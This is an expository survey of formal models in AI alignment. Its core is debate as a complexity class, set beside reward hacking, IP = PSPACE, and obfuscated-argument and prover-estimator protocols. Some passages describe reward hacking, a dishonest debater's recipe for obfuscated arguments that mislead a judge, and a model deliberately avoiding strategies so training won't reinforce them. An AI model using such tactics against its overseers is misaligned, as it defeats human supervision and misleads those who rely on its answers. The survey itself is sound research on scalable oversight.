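# Formal abstractions in AI alignment that outsiders can work on directly

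## What a formal abstraction must do for an outsider

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist who took leave in 2022 to work on alignment at OpenAI, said in an October 2025 talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, that recent progress was almost entirely empirical, with researchers trying things and seeing what works. He wanted to know what theorists could do. Some alignment researchers have tried to give theorists problems to work on by building formal abstractions, which are mathematically defined stand-ins for part of the alignment problem that a person can study without knowing the rest of it. They hope that outsiders, people whose training and earlier publications are in complexity theory, cryptography or mathematics, will prove things about the stand-ins, and that the proofs will help with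 real AI systems.

One of the main candidates is debate, which is used to study how much a weak judge can learn by watching two stronger systems argue. Single-prover proofs and prover-verifier games are used to study what one untrusted system can prove to a weaker checker. The toy model of superposition is used to study how a neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to get a model to report what it has learned where people cannot check. The last candidate is AIXI, a model of an ideal reward-maximiser, which is used to study how such a system would behave and what the ideal leaves out.

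### Training on a signal that can be wrong

Developers shape a language model's behaviour by training a neural network against a signal, which may be a reward that a program computes or a person's judgement of which answer is better. Training pushes the network towards whatever scores well. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard that signal is to supply. In the easiest tasks, such as labelling a picture, people can do the task themselves and the network can copy them. In harder tasks, such as steering a simulated robot through a backflip joint by joint, people can't do the task but can recognise a good result. In the hardest tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice even with an explanation attached, so the signal becomes unreliable.

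Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the intended task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for each mess it cleans and so makes more messes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compare a proxy reward, the one used in training, with the true reward, and call the proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies (rules that choose each action with some probability), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. This follows because expected reward is linear in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there.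 When two non-constant linear functions do not point the same way, moving in some direction raises one and lowers the other.

A better judge would help, but judging gets harder as models improve. Scalable oversight means supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor could not check unaided. The term's meaning has shifted a little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human attention and a 2022 definition about systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Both concerns apply to AI agents, which can act faster than a person can review and can work outside the reviewer's expertise, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

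### Finding an answer and checking it

Computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has an exact version of the gap between doing a task and judging it. Take the formula

$$(x_1 \lor \lnot x_2)\land(x_2 \lor x_3)\land(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_3),$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A satisfying assignment is a choice of true or false for each variable that makes the whole formula true. Setting $x_1$ and $x_2$ to true and $x_3$ to false works, and one pass through the three brackets confirms it. Finding such a choice is another matter once the formula is large. A hundred variables allow $2^{100}$ assignments, about $10^{30}$, and every known method needs exponentially growing time on some formulas.

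P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a witness, such as a satisfying assignment, that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, because a machine can try the candidate witnesses one after another and reuse the same memory each time. It also contains the problem of deciding who wins a board game under perfect play, provided the number of moves is polynomial. Most theorists believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE.

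Theorists often describe NP as a conversation between a powerful, untrusted prover and a much weaker verifier. The prover sends an assignment, and the verifier checks it against the brackets and accepts or rejects it. The prover need not be honest, because no assignment would pass if its claim were false. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the British government's AI Security Institute, frames scalable oversight in these terms, as the question of whether a trusted verifier with limited computing power can learn to solve tasks by interacting with a stronger prover that it cannot trust.

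Later proofs also need the concept of an oracle, a function that an algorithm can query but not inspect. Each query counts as one step. In the alignment literature, the oracle usually stands for human judgement. This fits rather well, because a person can answer a question, but nobody can write down the procedure that produced the answer.

### The quantum circuit as a standard of comparison

Quantum computing has a similar division of labour. In *A Physics-Free Introduction to the Quantum Computation Model*, a primer that grew out of a 2002 talk, Fenner separates the question of whether anyone can build a large, reliable quantum computer from the question of what one could do with it. The first belongs mainly to physics and engineering, but computer scientists can work on the second using a model that takes a paragraph to state.

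The state of $n$ qubits is a vector of $2^n$ complex numbers, called amplitudes, one for each string $x$ of $n$ bits:

$$|\psi\rangle=\sum_{x\in\{0,1\}^n}a_x|x\rangle,\qquad \sum_x|a_x|^2=1.$$

A gate acts on one or two qubits and multiplies the state by a unitary matrix. The inverse of a unitary matrix is its conjugate transpose, so the state vector keeps length 1. Measuring all the qubits yields the string $x$ with probability $|a_x|^2$ and leaves the machine in the state $|x\rangle$. A circuit is a sequence of gates followed by a measurement. It is efficient if the number of gates is polynomial in $n$ and an ordinary computer can produce the circuit's description in polynomial time.

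Fenner gets the model from ordinary randomised circuits by allowing negative matrix entries and requiring gates to preserve the sum of the squares of the state vector's entries instead of the plain sum. (Real numbers are enough.) The negative entries make the difference. The Hadamard gate, $H$, takes $|0\rangle$ to $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$, and measuring at that point would be a fair coin toss. A second coin toss would leave the result random, but a second $H$ without a measurement in between returns the qubit to $|0\rangle$ with certainty, because the two routes to $|1\rangle$ have amplitudes $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, which cancel.

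Simon (1997), in *On the Power of Quantum Computation*, first presented in 1994, turned this cancellation into an exponential advantage. An oracle computes a function $f$ on $n$-bit strings. Either $f$ gives every input a different output, or there is a hidden non-zero string $s$ such that two different inputs share an output exactly when one is the other with the bits marked by $s$ flipped, written $x'=x\oplus s$. The task is to tell which, and to find $s$ if it exists. The quantum routine is short:

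1. Apply $H$ to each of $n$ zeros, giving every string $x$ the same amplitude.
2. Query the oracle once, so that each $x$ carries $f(x)$ along with it.
3. Apply $H$ to each bit of $x$ again and measure, which yields a string $y$.

If $s$ exists, the inputs $x$ and $x\oplus s$ lead to the same final configuration, and its amplitude is

$$2^{-n}(-1)^{x\cdot y}\left(1+(-1)^{s\cdot y}\right),$$

where $s\cdot y$ counts the positions at which both strings have a 1. An odd count makes the amplitude zero. Each run therefore returns a random $y$ that overlaps with $s$ in an even number of places, which is one linear equation about $s$. Suppose $n=3$ and $s=110$. A run that returns 001 shows that the last bit of $s$ is 0, and a run that returns 110 shows that its first two bits are equal, which leaves only 110. In general about $n$ runs suffice, and comparing $f$ at the all-zero string and at the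 recovered string shows whether the answer is right.

A classical machine learns nothing until it queries two inputs that differ by exactly $s$. Simon proved by counting pairs that a classical machine making $2^{n/4}$ queries can tell the two cases apart with probability at most $\tfrac12+2^{-n/2}$. For $n=100$, about 33 million queries improve on guessing by less than one part in $10^{15}$. Both halves of the argument use linear algebra and counting, with no physics beyond the rules above.

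The problem was artificial, and the first conference to receive the paper rejected it. Shor (2022), in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, recalls being on the conference's committee and arguing for acceptance. He knew that discrete logarithms, which some cryptography relies on, can also be computed by finding a hidden period. In April 1994 he found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for them, and days later one for factoring. In *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, Shor wrote that no one knew how to build a machine that could run them.

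Shor had taken a good deal of physics at college and thinks it helped him follow an early talk on quantum Turing machines. But in the late 1980s he heard a talk on quantum key distribution, a method for sharing secret keys, and considered the open problem of proving it secure. He gave up because he could not see how to turn quantum mechanics into mathematics that would support a rigorous proof. In 2000, with the theory of quantum error correction available, he and John Preskill found a simple proof.

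### Four tests

The history suggests four questions to ask about an abstraction meant for outsiders. The first is whether they can understand the object from its definition alone. Aaronson writes in his doctoral thesis, *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, that nearly all research on quantum computing requires only working with complex vectors, without wave-particle duality or even Schrödinger's equation. Alexei Kitaev, who was in Russia when he heard about the factoring result and could not get the paper, worked out a different proof.

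Answers also have to be checkable by someone other than their author. Shor's colleague Jeff Lagarias found a small, easily fixed error when he checked the discrete-logarithm algorithm. In his slides *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (May 2023) said that science generally needs either data or a clear mathematical theory, something external that shows researchers when they are wrong, and that alignment had neither until very recently.

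The abstraction must also leave hard questions open, because a theorist has no reason to keep working on a model whose questions are all easy. Simon's paper ends with a page of hard questions. Alignment seems to have plenty of them. UK AISI lists ten subproblems about debate alone, one of which is just to reduce a factor in a circuit-size bound or prove that the bound is tight. In a post on its agenda, the institute's alignment team says it expects many gaps in current approaches to become well-defined subproblems within existing fields, and that it plans to fund experts who do not yet work on alignment.

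Finally, results should translate back to the real system. Quantum computing nearly failed this requirement. Rolf Landauer objected in May 1994 that a computation of $N$ steps would need each step accurate to about $1/N$, and factoring numbers of cryptographic size takes roughly a billion steps. Physicists thought such accuracy impossible, and two of them called the quantum computer "the experimenter's nightmare", as *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021) recounts. The usual remedy, keeping spare copies, also seemed unavailable because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. Shor then found a code that spreads one qubit over nine and corrects an error in any one of them without copying the state. Within two and a half years of the factoring algorithm, theorists had shown that reliable computation is possible on noisy hardware if the noise is low enough, a result known as the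 threshold theorem.

Theorists could make that repair because they knew from quantum mechanics that the assumption of perfect gates was false and what imperfect gates could do. They added noise to the model and proved a new theorem. Even then, Simon cautioned in 1997 that nobody knew how well the assumed errors matched those of a practical machine.

Alignment has no accepted theory that justifies its abstractions. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ that returns true or false. Physics justifies the unitary matrix, but nothing comparable justifies $H$, and they call their complexity arguments "analogies only". UK AISI notes that human biases correlate across judges and over time, so adding more judges may not cancel them. The definition of reward hacking has a similar gap, since it takes the true reward as a given function, and nobody can write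 that function down for a general-purpose assistant. Aaronson points out that the well-known theorems about provers and verifiers all presuppose a mathematical statement to verify, and that finding one for "this AI will do what I want" may be most of the problem.

Unlike quantum theorists in 1994, alignment researchers already have machines to experiment on. They can build a protocol, run it with language models and people, and see whether it behaves as the theorem predicts. This is weaker than a derivation from physical law, because an experiment covers only the models and tasks tested, and a method that passes may still fail with a much more capable system.

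### How far a result reaches

Because no theory guarantees the translation, it has to be established case by case, and there are degrees of it. A scale with four steps is enough to compare cases:

- **Theorem only.** Someone has proved a result about the abstraction, and nobody has tried it on a trained system.
- **Toy system.** Someone has run an experiment on a small network or an artificial task built to resemble the abstraction.
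- **Real language model.** The experiment uses a model that people also use for other purposes.
- **Developer's use.** A company that builds AI systems applies the method in its own training or evaluation.

The scale measures reach, not mathematical merit. An impossibility proof may never leave the lowest step and still save people years of work on a method that cannot succeed. The top step is hard to observe from outside because developers do not publish all their work. For scalable oversight, *Comprehension Audits* found progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI developer using such a protocol in production as of October 2026.

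## Debate as a complexity class

Debate is a proposal for scalable oversight. Irving and colleagues described it in 2018 as a game between two agents:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

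The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. A developer would train both agents by self-play, in which a network improves by playing against copies of itself, as the strongest Go programs do. After training, the developer can stop at step 2 and use the answer without running a debate.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and the judge prefers Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. She also loses if she switches to Hawaii, because she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska. The agents never compare the beaches or the temperatures, because the debate follows a single path through the tree of all possible arguments. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only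 if both agents chose their moves well.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. They use complexity theory to work out how much a judge could learn if both agents played perfectly.

### From a person to a polynomial-time judge

The model replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$, which reads the question and the statements and returns 1 or 0. The debaters have unlimited computing power, so only the judge's computation is limited. For a yes-or-no question, Alice wants $H$ to return 1 and Bob wants it to return 0.

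If nobody makes a statement, $H$ has to answer the question $q$ alone, and it can solve exactly the problems in P. If Alice makes one statement $x$ and Bob is absent, the answer is yes when some $x$ makes $H(q,x)=1$. This is NP, with $x$ as the witness, and it corresponds to ordinary training on human ratings, where a person judges an answer directly. Bob's reply $y$ adds a second quantifier:

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

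which reads "there is an $x$ such that for every $y$, $H$ returns 1". Each further statement adds another quantifier, alternating between "there is" for Alice and "for every" for Bob.

Two very small formulas show how this works as a game. Complexity courses call it the formula game, and Goldberg (2022), in *Computational Complexity; slides 9, HT 2022 PSPACE-complete problems, alternating TMs*, presents it as two players, ∃ and ∀, taking turns to assign truth values to variables. Take first

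$$\exists x\,\forall y\;(x\lor y)\land(x\lor\lnot y).$$

Alice sets $x$ to true. Each bracket contains $x$, so both are true whatever Bob does, and Alice wins. Had she set $x$ to false, the formula would have shrunk to "$y$ and not $y$", and she would have lost. The second formula is

$$\exists x\,\forall y\;(x=y).$$

Bob sees Alice's choice and picks the opposite, so he always wins and the formula is false. If Bob had to choose first, Alice could copy him and win, so the order of play matters.

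If Alice and Bob have one variable each, a judge could try every case without help. If Bob has a hundred variables, an unaided judge faces $2^{100}$ cases when checking Alice's choice. In a debate, Bob picks the one case he thinks will defeat her, and the judge evaluates the formula once.

### Why debate equals PSPACE

A yes-or-no problem is in the class DEBATE if, for some polynomial-time judge, Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. The debate has a polynomial number of statements, each of polynomial length. When the answer is no, Bob can force a win, because one of the two players always can in a finite game without draws or hidden information. The proof that DEBATE equals PSPACE has two halves.

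The first half turns any PSPACE problem into a debate. It starts with a program that uses $s$ bits of memory, including the bits that store its current line.

1. The memory has at most $2^s$ possible states. A program that returned to an earlier state would loop forever, so a program that halts does so within $2^s$ steps. Let it wipe its memory before accepting and then stay put, so that there is a single accepting state.
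2. Write $R_k(A,B)$ for the claim that the program goes from state $A$ to state $B$ in $2^k$ steps. The answer to the original question is yes exactly when $R_s$ holds between the starting state and the accepting state.
3. Any run of $2^k$ steps has a midpoint $M$, so $R_k(A,B)$ holds when there is an $M$ for which both $R_{k-1}(A,M)$ and $R_{k-1}(M,B)$ hold. Writing out both halves would double the formula's length at every level. A "for every" avoids this:

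$$R_k(A,B)=\exists M\,\forall h\in\{1,2\}\; R_{k-1}(A_h,B_h),$$

where $(A_1,B_1)=(A,M)$ and $(A_2,B_2)=(M,B)$.

4. After $s$ levels only $R_0$ is left, the claim that one particular step of the program is correct, which is easy to check.

The result is a quantified Boolean formula of polynomial length, and the debate is the formula game played on it. Alice names the state halfway through the run, Bob chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat this until only one step is left for $H$ to check. For $s=100$, a hundred rounds are enough to decide a computation that may take $2^{100}$ steps.

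The second half shows that debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. A program can determine who wins by trying the possible debates one at a time. At each point it tries a statement, works out the result, records one bit and erases its working before trying the next statement. It needs only enough memory to store one debate and run $H$, which is a polynomial amount. Irving and colleagues prove only the first half, citing a textbook for the formula. The lecture notes *Alternating Turing machines* (2022) give the second half as a straightforward simulation.

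Irving and colleagues also apply the halving trick to counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second claim. Alice says that two of the three lie between 8 and 11, and Bob disputes that. She says that one of those two is 8 or 9, Bob disputes that too, and she has to say which. She picks 9, and the judge finds that 9 is 3 times 3. The judge has done a few additions and tested one number. For 100-bit numbers the same debate takes about a hundred rounds, though the range contains $2^{100}$ numbers and nobody knows a short witness that would let a judge check such a count directly.

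The mathematics was already known in 2018. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer defined a Turing machine whose steps can make both "there is" and "for every" choices, and proved that it can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems an ordinary machine can solve in polynomial memory. Irving and colleagues added the interpretation, in which two trained networks make the two kinds of choice and a person does the final check. A complexity theorist therefore needs almost no introduction to the model.

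The judge does not need to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a judge must read. In their protocol, Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit that computes the answer, and Bob either accepts or points to a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. This takes $\log_2 m+3$ bits for a circuit of $m$ gates, or about 23 bits for a million gates. By treating the judge's procedure as the circuit, they prove that the judge needs to read only $O(\log n)$ bits for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, where $n$ is the length of the input.

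They also found a link to circuit lower bounds, a hard open problem. Proving that some problem in NP needs at least $\log_2 n+6$ bits would also prove that it needs circuits of at least $8n$ gates, and the best lower bound proved so far for an explicit problem is about $5n$. However, the bit counts apply to steps that are simple logic gates. If one step were a person's opinion of a paragraph, the judge would have to read the paragraph.

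### Why the proof has to survive an oracle

A theorem relativises if it still holds when all parties can query the same arbitrary oracle. This matters for debate because the oracle stands for human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi, three MIT researchers who use tools from cryptography, quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) as claiming that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

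Both halves of the DEBATE = PSPACE proof still work when the programs and $H$ can query an oracle. In one half, the last disputed step of the program under debate may be an oracle query, which $H$ checks by making the same query. In the other half, the program that searches through all debates makes whatever queries $H$ would make.

The best-known theorem about a single prover, IP = PSPACE, fails the test. IP is the class of problems for which one untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier that tosses coins and asks follow-up questions. The theorem seems at first to make the second debater unnecessary. Its proof turns logical formulas into polynomials. "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$, "not $x$" becomes $1-x$, and "$x$ or $y$" becomes $1-(1-x)(1-y)$. These polynomials agree with the formulas when the variables are 0 or 1, but they also have values elsewhere. For example, the last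 one equals $-7$ at $x=3$ and $y=5$. The verifier asks the prover about the polynomials and checks the replies at randomly chosen numbers. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the verifier almost always catches a lie.

The verifier's random tests no longer work when the formula includes a person's judgement. Chen and colleagues use the example of a long legal contract whose every passage has to be right by human standards. Suppose it has 10,000 clauses, numbered in binary, and the claim is that a given lawyer would accept all of them. The lawyer can assess clause 0110, but the tests would also require her to assess clauses with digits like 3 and 5, which don't exist. Checking 100 clauses at random would miss a single bad one 99 times out of 100, and the lawyer's opinion of one clause may not reveal anything about the next. A second debater, Bob, solves this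 problem by naming the bad clause, which the lawyer then reads.

Competition between provers doesn't guarantee this property. Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that if a verifier can keep information from two competing provers, they can help it solve every problem in EXP (those solvable in exponential time), not just those in PSPACE. Gutoski and Watrous note in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* that this proof uses the same conversion into arithmetic as IP = PSPACE. Theorists call these contests refereed games, and their *Class Description* in an online catalogue of complexity classes accordingly lists the equality with EXP as unrelativised. The original debate game avoids this difficulty because all its information is public and its proof doesn't depend on how $H$ works internally.

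The requirement is a rule of thumb that applies when the judge is a person or some other black box. When the task is checking a formal mathematical proof, the whole verifier is a known program, so single-prover methods work. Chen and colleagues also found special cases in which a single prover is enough even with an oracle, such as computations whose result doesn't change when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong.

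### Ranking other proposals

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) applies the same analysis to other ways of training AI systems with human help. It models the person as a polynomial-time algorithm that can consult the AI model during training. A proposal reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the person has a strategy under which every model that is optimal for the training objective answers correctly.

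| Proposal | How the person supervises | Class reached |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The model copies the person's answers | P |
| Amplification | The model copies a person who can put sub-questions to it | PSPACE |
| Recursive reward modelling | The person rates behaviour with help from earlier models | PSPACE |
| Debate | The person judges two competing models | PSPACE |
| Market making | One model predicts the person's conclusion while another looks for arguments that would change the prediction | EXP |
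| Debate with cross-examination | Debaters can question copies of their opponent that cannot see its earlier answers | NEXP |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | The person can refer to texts too long to read | R |

NEXP is the version of NP in which checking the witness may take exponential time, and R contains every problem that some program can solve in finite time, however long.

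Most of these results are lower bounds, so a proposal may be stronger than its place in the table suggests. Hubinger marked the list as out of date because a follow-up post of 22 July 2020 moved amplification without pointers from PSPACE to EXP. The training method was the same, but someone had found a better strategy for the person. A gap between two rows can therefore reflect how much effort went into the proofs.

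The assumption of optimal models is a bigger problem. One commenter on the post argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so nobody can build the optimal models in the proofs, and a safety argument about those models doesn't show that the ones people do build are safe. For the higher rows, this objection doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, because theorists have proved that EXP is larger than P, so no polynomial-time model could behave optimally on every problem in EXP. Choosing a higher class therefore also moves the ideal further from anything a developer could train.

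Another commenter replied that complexity classes were only an analogy. A person can solve a satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is NP-complete, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, while people have fixed limits on time and attention. On this view, the results are still useful, much as engineers trust a learning algorithm more if it provably converges under ideal conditions.

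That defence supports a modest use of the table. Imitation can't exceed the person even with perfect training, whereas the other methods could in principle, so the comparison shows where human supervision would be the bottleneck. It doesn't measure what happens when the models make mistakes, so it gives no reason to prefer market making to debate. For example, the formula $\exists x\,\forall y\,(x=y)$ is false, but if Alice sets $x$ to true and Bob carelessly sets $y$ to true, the judge correctly computes that the two are equal and accepts the claim. A debate transcript is therefore evidence only if the loser played well, unlike a proof, which anyone can check afterwards.

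### The MNIST experiment

Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, on a task small enough for a computer to search for nearly optimal moves. It used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They first trained a neural network to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen non-zero pixels, then used it as the judge without training it further.

Both debaters saw the whole image, and the experimenters assigned one to be honest and the other to lie. Each claimed a digit, and then they took turns revealing one non-zero pixel to the judge. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. The debater whose digit got the higher score from the judge won. Both debaters were search programs rather than trained networks. They picked each move by Monte Carlo tree search, which played out 10,000 possible continuations.

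In the main version, the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. The honest debater got credit for an image only by beating all nine possible lies, so the results are comparable with the judge's accuracy at naming one digit out of ten. In a harder version, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, so it could switch lies during the game.

| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar can change its story | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
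|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Most of the benefit depended on the commitment. In the theory, too, short debates are powerful because each side has to stick to one line of argument. The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters were not allowed to reveal black pixels. Otherwise, an honest debater could refute an 8 by showing black where an 8 would have ink.

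On the four-step scale this is a toy system. It shows that an honest player can have an advantage before a weak judge when both sides search well. The experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the opposition, since a helpful honest player with no opponent would also have picked more informative pixels. The experiment left out training and human judgement. Irving and colleagues also built a website where one person judges while two others argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each of the two can reveal a single pixel. They reported that lying was extremely difficult, but they had only played the game informally.

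### What the theorem takes for granted

The judge $H$ has limited time but never makes a mistake. In a post on systematic human error, UK AISI describes this as assuming that some procedure built on human answers would give a safe result if someone ran it in full, and that debate only removes the need to do so. Human biases could make this false. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. A debate follows one path, so Bob's refutation may use a premise that both debaters accept and the judge wrongly rejects. Unreliable judges also change the incentives. A losing agent may gain by trying a risky lie that works one time in ten, but it would have no such chance against an error-free $H$.

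The theorem describes the equilibrium of the game, where neither agent can do better by changing its strategy, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory showing that self-play reliably reaches it. They describe a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the first agent that starts lying again. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) adds that a model might deliberately avoid certain high-reward strategies so that training won't reinforce them, and concludes that debate needs a guarantee that the agents explore properly. The agents also have to be about equally strong, or the better one could lie in ways the other can't refute. Self-play helps by using the same network for both, but Chen and colleagues still doubt that equal ability and one truthful debater are realistic assumptions.

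Finally, the debaters have unlimited computing power. To defend the true number of primes below $2^n$, Alice has to know the count for every half-range that Bob disputes. To refute a false count, Bob has to know which of her figures is wrong. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, which is infeasible for 200-bit numbers. An honest agent that can't do the calculation may be unable to defend a true answer, and a dishonest one can make an obfuscated argument, a chain of claims with a flaw that neither side can find.

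## Debate between computationally limited debaters

Obfuscated arguments first appeared in debates between people. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions before human judges, and changed the rules each time a dishonest debater found a new trick. They had no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater defends a false answer with a long argument that has only a few wrong steps, and neither side knows which steps those are.

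### A flaw that neither debater can find

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding a factor, so both debaters know it has prime factors. The dishonest debater denies this, arguing in two steps that there is no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. At least one step is false. An honest debater who could always tell which one could factor RSA-2048 by asking the same question about smaller and smaller ranges, but no known method can factor it in a reasonable time. The honest debater therefore has to guess. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range in two, the honest debater guesses again, and this repeats until the debate ends, almost always at a number that isn't a factor, where the dishonest debater's claim is true.

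The honest debater could protest that one of the steps must be wrong, even if nobody can say which, but a dishonest debater can make the same protest against a long honest proof. The judge can't easily tell these cases apart, because any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the dishonest one. The judge has to either trust arguments that nobody can fault, and so accept lies, or distrust them, and so reject many that are long and true.

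Barnes and Christiano doubted that the factoring example would fool a judge, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. In their physics debates, the honest debater had no such explanation to give. The general recipe is to pick a sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and support your answer if the judge assumes it. You argue for it, then do the same again one level down. After many repetitions, you either happen to be defending something true or have a stock of false assumptions to argue from, without needing to know which ones are false.

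In the 2018 proof that debate reaches PSPACE, Alice splits a computation into halves and Bob disputes the half that contains the error. A debater with unlimited computing power can always find that half, but a limited debater may be unable to, so the guarantee no longer holds. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a written proof that a polynomial-time checker with random numbers can verify. MA is the randomized version of NP, and in the 2018 model a single AI system whose answers a person rates already reaches NP.

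They thought two kinds of argument would still be safe: those small enough to check in full, and those robust enough to hold unless they contain many flaws. Each later protocol relies on one or the other.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) has Bob, rather than the judge, check the full argument. It assumes that there is a complete argument that a person could check step by step, given enough time, and that its length $T$ is polynomial in the size of the question. Alice writes out all $T$ steps. Bob names one that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

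Obfuscation fails here because Alice must write out every step. Each step follows from a few earlier ones by a simple rule or a single human judgement, so Bob can check them in order and stop at the first mistake. For an argument of a million steps, Bob does about a million small checks and the person does one. But Bob must predict what the person would say at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that AI systems may not be that accurate.

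Under these assumptions the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and needs only $O(T\log T)$ steps of work to do so. The number of questions put to a person stays constant however long the argument is. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater and the judge both have a manageable task. The judge cross-examines separate copies of the debaters instead of reading the whole argument, so a lying Alice can't adjust her earlier steps to suit Bob's objection.

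People often disagree, so a second version of the protocol treats human answers as random. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. For each study, she states the probability that a human rater would see a clear flaw. If she says 3/4 and Bob objects, raters look at that study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them see one.

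Small errors are a bigger danger in this version, because an error of $1/T$ at each of $T$ steps can add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore requires a bound, $K$, on how much the final probability can change relative to the largest error in any one judgement, and the number of human answers grows with $K^2$. Even with $K=1$, the published rules require the judge to test Alice's figure to within 1/600, which takes millions of human answers about a single disputed step. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the honest side wins at least three debates in five, so a developer would also have to repeat the debate and take the majority result.

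The more basic problem is the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) distinguishes the short form of a computation, which an AI system can follow, from the long form, which a person could judge. Even if the long form is polynomial in length, it can be far too long for any system to write out. To avoid writing it, the debaters have to break the question down as they go and explore only part of it, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

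### Estimating where a flaw might be

Code review suggests a way around this. Finding a bug in a large code change is hard, but a reviewer can often estimate which parts are likely to contain one and ask for more tests there. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) gives Bob a similar task. He no longer has to say which sub-claim is false, only how likely each one is to be true.

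1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into $q$ sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims. Together they imply a new probability for the original question.
4. If the new figure differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the gap. If it differs in the opposite direction, she loses points.
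5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the two repeat the process on it. At the bottom, a human judgement replaces Bob's new figure.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the 2018 rules Bob has to find the false one, but in this protocol he gives each sub-claim a 1% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.01 and she gains very little by attacking it. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to 0.0001.

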